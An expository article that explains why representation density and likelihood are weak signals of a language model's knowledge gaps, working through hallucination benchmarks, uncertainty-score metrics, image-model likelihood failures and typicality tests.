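# Why representation density is an unreliable signal of what a model does not know

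## What density measures, and what it means for a model not to know

A machine-learning model learns from examples that cover the world unevenly. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from a huge body of text, which will mention Paris in millions of passages and a given Faroese village in perhaps three. Density describes how closely examples are packed around a given point. It can be measured among inputs or among representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from each input on the way to its output. Models tend to make more mistakes where they had few examples to learn from, so researchers have tried using low density as a sign that a model does not know something. This might help them train models to say "I don't know".

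Density is an appealing signal of what a model does not know because anyone with access to the model can compute it without knowing the correct answers. However, it has performed poorly in experiments, and several of the reasons can be seen in the definitions.

Such a guide would be useful because leading models still guess a great deal. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Its updated test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer.

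In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Carbon gets 58 questions in 100 right and misses 42, and 11% of 42 is about five wrong answers. A model with the same accuracy and a rate of 59% would give about 25. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on this test, after Claude Fable 5.2, so high accuracy evidently does not ensure a low rate.

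### The basic terms

Density is the probability a fitted model assigns per unit of volume around a point. For a bell curve of adult height with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the density at 170 cm is about 0.04 per centimetre, so roughly 4% of people fall in the one-centimetre band around that height. At 200 cm, the density is ninety times lower. These values would change with a different choice of curve or sample. Intuitions from one dimension can also mislead when each point has thousands of coordinates, because the points of highest density can then lie outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall.

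Likelihood is the density or probability that a trained generative model assigns to an input. A language model computes the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or text fragments, each given everything before it. If a model gives the two tokens of "Skopje" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 after some question, the likelihood of that answer is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This product, called the sequence probability, is a baseline measure of uncertainty that takes little extra compute, since the model already computes the token probabilities.

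A hidden state is the vector of activations that a network computes at one layer for one token or input. In a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, for example, the last word of "The capital of France is" has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at layer 20. To measure density, a researcher runs a reference set of texts through the model, collects the hidden states, fits a distribution to them and checks how far a new hidden state lies from it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) combined with Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it. The density comes from this second, much simpler model that the researcher fits to the activations, not from the language model itself.

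An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data or a chosen reference set. For example, a chest X-ray is out of distribution for a classifier trained on holiday photographs. Language models learn from text so broad that few inputs are unlike all of it, so researchers usually choose a narrower reference set and call an input unfamiliar if it is unlike that set.

A knowledge gap is a question whose correct answer the model cannot produce from what it learned in training, such as a question asking for the middle name of a village schoolteacher whom no training document mentions. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Gaps are awkward to label because they differ between models. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, therefore labelled them separately for each model in their benchmark, counting an answerable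 question as beyond a model when that model failed it.

### From rare to unknown

The reasoning behind density as a signal of ignorance has four steps:

1. Something is rare in the training data.
2. Therefore its representations lie in a sparse region.
3. Therefore the model does not know about it.
4. Therefore the model should abstain.

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They attribute epistemic uncertainty partly to limited or biased training data, as when a model trained mostly on English has to handle a language with few written resources. They add that a model is more likely to fabricate when it has to answer in an area where it lacks knowledge.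 Their account links scarce data to ignorance, and ignorance to invented answers, without referring to the geometry of hidden states.

The assumption that rare subjects have sparse representations therefore needs testing. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, which does not require the model to represent rare subjects far from common ones. Sentences about an obscure village look much like sentences about any other village, so their hidden states could well lie in a dense region even when the model lacks facts about the village.

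Rarity is supposed to cause sparseness, but someone using the score sees only the sparseness and has to infer the cause. Odd spelling, an unusual format or a text much longer than those in the reference set could each push a hidden state into an empty region, and none of them implies that the model lacks a fact. It is just as unreliable to infer from a crowded region that the model knows a particular fact. A crowded region shows that the model has processed many similar inputs, but it may have been trained on a thousand articles about a singer, none of which names the singer's grandmother.

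A model may abstain because a question is faulty rather than because it lacks knowledge. Ren and colleagues separate questions that have no unique answer, because they are ambiguous or incomplete, from questions that have one the model cannot reach. The model should ask for clarification in the first case and perhaps search the web in the second. The researchers asked 18 models to say which case applied and scored them by F1, which combines the share of cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right (100 is perfect). On knowledge-heavy questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising faulty questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits. The small open model Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, scored 69.8 and 4.0. So a model that often declines unanswerable questions may still be bad at noticing the gaps in its own knowledge, which are what density is supposed to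 find.

### Three questions for one score

Researchers and engineers often want a single number to tell them whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the answer is wrong, and whether the model lacks the fact. These are three different questions, though sometimes the answer to all of them is yes. If someone asks a model in a rare dialect for the name of a forgotten postmaster, the wording may well be unfamiliar, the name missing from what the model knows, and the answer made up. The hypothetical cases below cover every combination in which only one or two of the three are true.

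| Question and answer | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong answer? | Missing fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Into one basket go VII eggs and then V; how fares the basket?" The model replies "12 eggs". | Yes | No | No |
| "What is the capital of France?", spelled backwards. The model misreads it and replies "Rome". | Yes | Yes | No |
| A yes-or-no question in a rare dialect about an unrecorded village vote. The model guesses "yes" and is right. | Yes | No | Yes |
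| "Where was Mother Teresa born?" The model replies "Albania", though it names Skopje when the question comes in other words. | No | Yes | No |
| "What was the name of Albert Einstein's first dentist?" The model invents a name. | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Was Albert Einstein's first dentist left-handed?" The model guesses "no" and is right. | No | No | Yes |

Training a model to abstain requires the labels in the last column. Training on labels from a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would make the model refuse the egg sum, which it can do, and keep inventing names for Einstein's dentist. Labels that mark wrong answers are closer to what is needed, but they count the mistake about Mother Teresa as ignorance and the lucky guesses as knowledge. Mistakes like the one about Mother Teresa, which come from strong learned associations with the subject, are called associated hallucinations. Unassociated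 hallucinations draw on little that the model learned about the subject.

What a score can detect also depends on its input. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question alone from scores for a question together with a particular answer. Any score computed from the question alone must give "Skopje" and "Albania" the same value, so it cannot identify which is wrong. At best, it can estimate how likely the model is to answer that question incorrectly. A density score computed on the answer's hidden states can in principle distinguish the two, but it measures how typical the answer is of the reference set. Agnimo and colleagues give a plausible reason why this may not help. The same generator produces both hallucinated and correct answers, so a hallucinated answer need not look atypical in representation space.

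*Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) proposes a measure that, despite its name, scores agreement among a model's own answers, not the density of its activations. The method samples several distinct answers to the same prompt. A separate language-inference model then uses the text to classify each one as fully agreeing with the answer under test (1), irrelevant to it (½) or contradicting it (0). The score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gave to each sampled answer. If "Albania" carries 70% of the weight and "Skopje", which contradicts it, carries 30%, the semantic density of "Albania" is 0.7. Good results for this measure are therefore not evidence that sparse hidden states reveal ignorance.

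### Grading an uncertainty score

Experiments on these scores often use two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen non-error. The prediction-rejection ratio is how much quality improves when a user discards the answers with the highest uncertainty scores, as a share of the best possible improvement.

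Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and an uncertainty score ranks the answers from most to least uncertain: wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right. Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones gives 24 pairs. The wrong answer in first place ranks above all six right answers. The wrong answers in third and fourth place each rank above five, and the one in eighth place ranks above two. The score therefore orders 6 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 18 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 18/24 = 0.75.

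For the prediction-rejection ratio, we discard the answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and record what percentage of the remaining answers is correct. The table compares the uncertainty score's ordering with a perfect ordering, which discards all four wrong answers first, and with the reverse ordering, which discards the least uncertain answers first.

| Answers discarded | This score | Perfect ordering | Score reversed |
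|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 100 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 75.0 | 100 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 66.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 76.6 | 88.7 | 42.1 |

Discarding answers at random leaves 60% of the rest correct on average, however many are discarded. Agnimo and colleagues define the ratio as the score's gain over random discarding divided by the perfect ordering's gain, with gains measured from the areas under the three curves. Using the averages in the table in place of those areas gives (76.6 − 60) / (88.7 − 60) = 0.58, so the score achieves a little over half the improvement of a perfect ordering.

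The reversed score ranks only six of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.25, and its prediction-rejection ratio is (42.1 − 60) / (88.7 − 60) = −0.62. A user who trusted it would discard good answers and keep bad ones. A density score could behave like this if most of a model's errors were on plainly worded questions about famous people, while it correctly answered many oddly phrased sums. An AUROC of 0.25 still carries information, because a user could flip the score, but they would have to know that it ran backwards before seeing the correct answers, and for each new kind of question.

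If the target is changed from wrong answers to out-of-distribution inputs, the same AUROC calculation measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A score can do very well at this and still be no better than chance at finding errors, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which of the three questions it was computed for.

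## Image models that rated unfamiliar pictures as more likely than their training data

Detecting unfamiliar inputs should be the easiest job for a density score, because it does not involve judging whether answers are right. In 1994, the machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop suggested fitting a density model to a network's training inputs, so that the network could decline to make predictions for new inputs with low density. Researchers long lacked density models good enough for photographs, but by 2018 they had several. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these models could detect unfamiliar images and found that they sometimes assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to their training data.

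### The 2018 experiment

The researchers tested three types of generative model. A normalizing flow uses reversible steps to turn an image into an equally long list of numbers that should resemble a draw from a standard Gaussian. The image's likelihood is the Gaussian density of that list multiplied by a volume factor, which measures how much the steps stretch the space around the image. A PixelCNN predicts pixels one at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and researchers can only approximate the image's likelihood.

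In one test, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Images in both sets have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. A second test used Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) for training and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the unfamiliar set. These images have 784 numbers each.

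The table gives the results for Glow, a flow model. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means the model rates the image as more likely.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
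| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain black | 0.339 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images, and higher still to a blank grey square. The gap between SVHN and the new CIFAR-10 images is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the equivalent unit for natural logarithms). Histograms showed the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. The PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed the same shift on both pairs of datasets.

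Nalisnick and colleagues also tried averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, but the gap remained almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout. However, the effect ran in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, and one trained on MNIST did the same for Fashion-MNIST.

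Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the same finding for Glow at about the same time. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested PixelCNN++, a newer version of PixelCNN. They measured an AUROC of 0.095 for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 and 0.089 for telling MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, where guessing would give 0.5. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained Glow and RealNVP, an older flow, on CIFAR-10 and found AUROCs of 0.055 and 0.060 for detecting SVHN. When they trained both flows on SVHN instead, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was at least 0.98.

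Reversing the score would not fix the problem, because the reversed score would catch SVHN's house numbers but miss random noise. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 models on many other datasets and found an AUROC of 0.083 for SVHN and 1.000 for random noise.

### Why smaller variance raises the likelihood

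The effect does not require a neural network. Take a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions as the model, and score data that have the same mean of zero but a standard deviation σ of ½ in each dimension:

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖², where ‖x‖² averages d for the model's own samples and σ²d for the new data.

Average gap = ½(d − σ²d) = ½ × 3,072 × (1 − ¼) = 1,152 nats.

On a geometric average, the model therefore assigns the new data about 10^500 times the density of the data it describes perfectly. The new data lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, at a distance of about 28 instead of 55. Almost none of the model's own samples fall that close to the centre, and typicality tests try to exploit this.

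Nalisnick and colleagues argued that something similar happens with real images. They approximated the log-likelihood with a quadratic curve around a shared mean image, so that the gap in likelihood between two datasets depends on their variances. They applied this to a version of Glow whose volume factor is the same for every image. CIFAR-10's variances in the three colour channels, summed over all pixel positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, and SVHN's are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. Since SVHN varies less in every channel, the approximation predicts that it will have a higher likelihood whatever parameters the model learns. When they trained this version, SVHN did have the higher likelihood. They also moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihoods of both datasets rose.

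The approximation predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. With the measured variances in place of σ = ½, a Gaussian that treats all pixels as independent gives SVHN an advantage of only about 270 nats, far less than the 2,290 measured with ordinary Glow. SVHN's advantage in ordinary Glow came from the volume factor, while the Gaussian part of the likelihood was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be. Low variance is enough to cause a reversal, but something else in the pictures must also have affected these models' likelihoods.

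### Simple pictures and low entropy

Serrà and colleagues proposed that the models assign higher likelihoods to simpler pictures. When they ranked 12 datasets by their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single flat colour came first, followed by three sets of greyscale images with large empty backgrounds. Colourful pictures of traffic signs came second to last, and random noise came last.

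To test the idea, they simplified random noise in stages, averaging it over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then 4 × 4, and so on up to 32 × 32, which leaves a single colour. None of these images resembles a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet the likelihood rose at every stage. They then measured the complexity of ordinary images by the size of their losslessly compressed files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They concluded that a file compressor, which has never seen the training set, would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the generative model does.

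To correct for this, they subtract the bits per dimension in the compressed file from the bits per dimension under the generative model. A high value of the resulting score, S, marks an image as unfamiliar. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 photograph needs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 in the compressed file, while a house number needs 2.4 and 2.9. The photograph scores −1.5 and the house number −0.5, so S correctly marks the house number as less familiar.

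The table shows how well S, computed with a compressor called FLIF, worked for models trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, consist of small photographs of everyday things.

| Unfamiliar set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
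| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the worst failures but helps much less with photographs that differ from the training set only in what they depict. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score is barely better than chance on CIFAR-100 and worse than the uncorrected score at detecting TinyImageNet. The values in the last row should ideally be 0.5, because those images come from the same source as the training data. Glow's 0.618 there suggests that part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 comes from a difference between training images and new images of any kind.

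Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) generalized this account in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. The average log-likelihood of a dataset under a model equals minus the dataset's entropy (how spread out it is) minus its divergence from the model (how badly the model describes it). A dataset that the model describes badly can therefore still get a high likelihood if its entropy is low enough. In the Gaussian example, halving the standard deviation lowers the new data's average log-likelihood by 977 nats through divergence but raises it by 2,129 through lower entropy, which gives the same net advantage of 1,152 nats.

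They acknowledged that entropy may not be the whole explanation. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them a likelihood of zero, however low their entropy. The trained models don't, so imperfect learning probably also contributes.

### What flows learn, and the shape they start from

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the flaw in how flows process images. Glow and RealNVP consist largely of coupling layers, which split the pixels into two groups, often in a checkerboard pattern, and use one group to predict the other. Better predictions give a higher likelihood. In most pictures, a pixel looks like its neighbours, so a layer trained on photographs of clothing can learn to copy neighbouring pixels without learning what a shirt looks like. The same copying can work just as well on handwritten digits.

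The researchers checked this by making copying harder. They first had each layer predict one half of the image from the other, so it couldn't use most neighbouring pixels. A flow trained on clothing still reconstructed the halves of digits almost perfectly from its second layer onwards, because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer read it back. When the researchers made this harder too, by passing information around four quarters of the image in turn, the flow gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. Adding a narrow bottleneck to each layer's prediction network had the same effect. However, with either change, flows trained on photographs of faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

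They also showed that flows can tell the datasets apart. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN separated the two cleanly, but it gave photographs of faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Ordinary training does not specify which unfamiliar images should get low likelihoods. The researchers proved that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both fit the training data equally well, so the model's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns.

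One of their experiments is closer to using density on hidden states. They trained RealNVP on 1,792 features per image from an existing image classifier instead of on pixels. With a model of CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 for detecting SVHN and from 0.560 to above 0.99 for detecting faces. Density is evidently more informative in a space that reflects what a picture shows, but the densities of SVHN's house numbers and CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles still overlapped considerably.

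Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models …*, attributed these high likelihoods to the prior, the distribution that flows and variational autoencoders start from. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, which has a single peak, while real datasets often form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A model that smoothly stretches one peak over two clusters is likely to leave some density in the gap between them.

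They first showed this with artificial points in two clusters on a plane. A flow with the usual single-peaked prior gave the training data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and points in the empty middle −4.87, which is not much lower. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the middle points fell to −40.11. They then trained Glow on the trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, assigning each type to its own peak. The average log-likelihood of MNIST digits fell from −1,372 to −2,680. An ordinary single-peaked model trained on trousers alone gave the digits −1,792, so most of the improvement came from separating the peaks rather than from the simpler training data.

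The method does not extend easily to varied images. Even a single CIFAR-10 category was too diverse, so the researchers had to pick out one cluster of similar images from each of two categories, and the effect on Glow was still limited. This explanation also cannot cover every failure, because PixelCNN fails in the same way without a Gaussian prior or coupling layers. PixelCNN does predict pixels from nearby ones, which is easy for any model when the picture is simple. Simplicity therefore looks like the most general of these explanations, though the details of each architecture make the problem better or worse.

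### Subtracting a background model

Like the compressor correction, the repair by Ren and colleagues compares two likelihoods. They noticed that the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood under a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing. Digits have a lot of black around them, and the model finds black background easy to predict. The method tries to cancel out the background in four steps:

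1. Train a generative model on the familiar data.
2. Make corrupted copies of the data by replacing randomly chosen pixel values with other values. Rates of 10% to 20% worked well in most of their experiments.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the corrupted copies. It should learn the general background but not the shapes of objects.
4. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's. A low result marks the input as unfamiliar.

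The invented log-likelihoods below show why this can reverse the ranking.

| Part of the image | Main model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt: background | −300 | −300 | 0 |
| Shirt: object | −900 | −1,500 | 600 |
| Shirt: total | −1,200 | −1,800 | 600 |
| Digit: background | −200 | −200 | 0 |
| Digit: strokes | −700 | −720 | 20 |
| Digit: total | −900 | −920 | 20 |

Likelihood alone ranks the digit (−900) as more familiar than the shirt (−1,200). But the main model's training on clothing helps it predict the shirt and hardly helps with the digit, so the difference ranks them correctly.

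This raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994 and for detecting SVHN from 0.095 to 0.930. An alternative from Choi and Jang's work, which averages several models' log-likelihoods and penalises disagreement between them, reached only 0.221 on MNIST in the same tests.

In a more realistic test, Ren and colleagues trained a model on short stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria and used it to detect bacteria discovered later. The plain likelihood did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.626, and the likelihood ratio raised this to 0.755. New bacteria were harder to detect the more closely their DNA resembled that of a known class. This suggests that missing facts may also be hard to detect when their subjects closely resemble familiar ones.

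The method assumes that an input divides into background and content that are roughly independent. It also assumes that both models predict the background equally well, because otherwise the background will not cancel. The corruption must be strong enough to destroy the content while leaving the background statistics intact, and the right amount differs between datasets. The researchers chose the amount using other unfamiliar data, such as pictures of letters for the clothing model and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model. They report that artificially generated unfamiliar data can serve instead, but both options require guessing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

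Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that such ratios work because the entropy of the incoming data appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels out. Their analysis also requires the background model to describe unfamiliar data about as well as familiar data, or better. If it describes unfamiliar data much worse, subtracting its very low log-likelihood makes that data look familiar again.

### Larger and newer models

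These early experiments used models that are small by current standards, and Serrà and colleagues found that their corrected score tended to improve with model size. Uncorrected likelihoods may not become more reliable as models improve. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained RealNVP models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that assigned the lowest likelihoods to new face photographs were poor detectors, but as those likelihoods rose, detection did not improve steadily and eventually got worse. The researchers argue that this is unsurprising, because the probability of an image among faces is different from the probability that it came from somewhere else.

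Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a much more modern image generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images, and can then generate new images by starting from pure noise. Theirs was trained at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They scored each image by its diffusion loss, which measures how badly the model removes noise from the image and approximates a bound on the image's likelihood.

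The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures such as stripes. The model had never trained on the texture collection, yet it often restored those pictures accurately after the researchers added noise to them. Its ability to remove noise carried over to images that a person would immediately recognise as a different kind of picture, much as the older flows' ability to predict neighbouring pixels had carried over from clothing to digits.

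## Typicality tests, and why even a perfect density is not enough

The clothing model in the 2018 experiment gave a plain black square a higher likelihood than any other image tested, yet nobody saw it generate one. An input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. Typicality tests compare an input's likelihood with the likelihoods that familiar inputs usually get, and flag large differences in either direction. They catch several of the datasets that plain likelihood missed. Researchers disagree about why these tests work, and in that dispute some have argued that density would be an unreliable guide even if a model had learned it perfectly.

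### The typical set

Consider a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. Each sample is a list of 1,000 independent numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the origin, where all the numbers are zero. But the squared length of a sample is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. This distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all samples fall between 29 and 34. The origin's advantage in log-density over a typical sample is:

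log p(0) − log p(x) = ½‖x‖² ≈ ½ × 1,000 = 500 nats

The density at the origin is thus about 10^217 times the density where samples usually fall. Samples rarely fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A thin shell at a distance of 31.6 has about 10^301 times the volume of an equally thin shell at half that distance. The density in the outer shell is lower by a factor of 10^163, but the shell still contains about 10^138 times as much probability.

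The formal definition of the typical set uses entropy, H, which is the average of −log p over the distribution's own samples. A batch of N inputs is typical if its average comes within a small margin ε of H:

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the entropy H is 1,419 nats. The origin has a negative log-density of 919 nats, which is 500 below H, so it fails the test for any ε below 500. For a single point, the condition simplifies to ½|1,000 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell around the origin.

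### Testing batches of images

Most of the researchers behind the 2018 experiment went on to turn this definition into a test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out images of the same kind. Record how far each batch's average negative log-likelihood lies from the estimate, in either direction.
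3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances. Setting a threshold by resampling like this is called a bootstrap.
4. Flag a new batch of M images if its average lies further from the estimate than the threshold.

The 2018 Glow results suggest why testing images in batches helps. House numbers differed from the CIFAR-10 training average by 1.0 bits per dimension. If single CIFAR-10 photographs varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6, the threshold for one image would be about 1.5, and most house numbers would pass. The average of ten photographs varies much less, so the threshold for a batch of ten would fall to about 0.5, and the test would flag nearly every batch of house numbers.

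The table shows what percentage of unfamiliar batches the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. NotMNIST consists of pictures of letters.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
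| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| Autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

The test reliably detected the pairs on which plain likelihood had failed when it was given ten images at a time, but it often missed them with only two. This matters for abstention because a model deciding whether to answer a question usually has only one input to test.

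Larger batches did not always help. PixelCNN gave letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so the test could not tell them apart at any batch size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on photographs of faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR-10 images would also have flagged the faces.

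The researchers also tried a version closer to the Gaussian picture, which checked whether the vector a flow computes from an image had a typical length. With Glow trained on clothing, it caught none of the digits at any batch size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 35% of house-number batches of 25, while the likelihood version caught all of them. This fits the earlier finding that the house numbers' advantage came from Glow's volume factor. So the thin shell is at best an analogy for what happens in these models.

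### Typical length, strange content

In 1,000 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 has length exactly √1,000, so it passes the typicality test. But samples look nothing like it. The average of a sample's coordinates has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, while this point's average is 1, more than 31 standard deviations away.

Li and colleagues point out that the origin would look perfectly typical if the test used the average instead of the length. They see no obvious reason to prefer one feature over the other. Testing both would not be enough either, since a point whose coordinates alternate between 1 and −1 passes both tests.

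*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for essentially any score based on the training distribution, there are other data sources that the score cannot detect better than chance. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, and two very different sources can produce the same distribution of scores.

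They illustrate this with samples from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. Moving each sample around the origin, at the same distance, onto a diagonal line turns the round cloud into a line but leaves every sample's density under the original Gaussian unchanged. Likelihood therefore cannot detect the difference, and neither can the typicality test, which uses only likelihoods. Any detector needs some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive.

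### Entropy or estimation error?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the typicality test allows for the entropy of the familiar data but not for that of the incoming data. The test checks only the sum of entropy and divergence, so a low value of one can offset a high value of the other. Suppose the model is the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, and the incoming data have coordinates that vary around 0.866 with a standard deviation of ½:

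| Data | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from the model | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own samples | 1,419 | 0 | 1,419 |
| Incoming data | 726 | 693 | 1,419 |

The incoming data are far from what the model describes, but their lower entropy masks the difference, so they would pass the test no matter how large the batch.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also extend their account of plain likelihood from averages to individual inputs. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average. If unfamiliar data have a higher log-likelihood by g on average, and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to s², then:

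P(an unfamiliar input gets a higher likelihood than a familiar one) ≥ 1 − s²/g²

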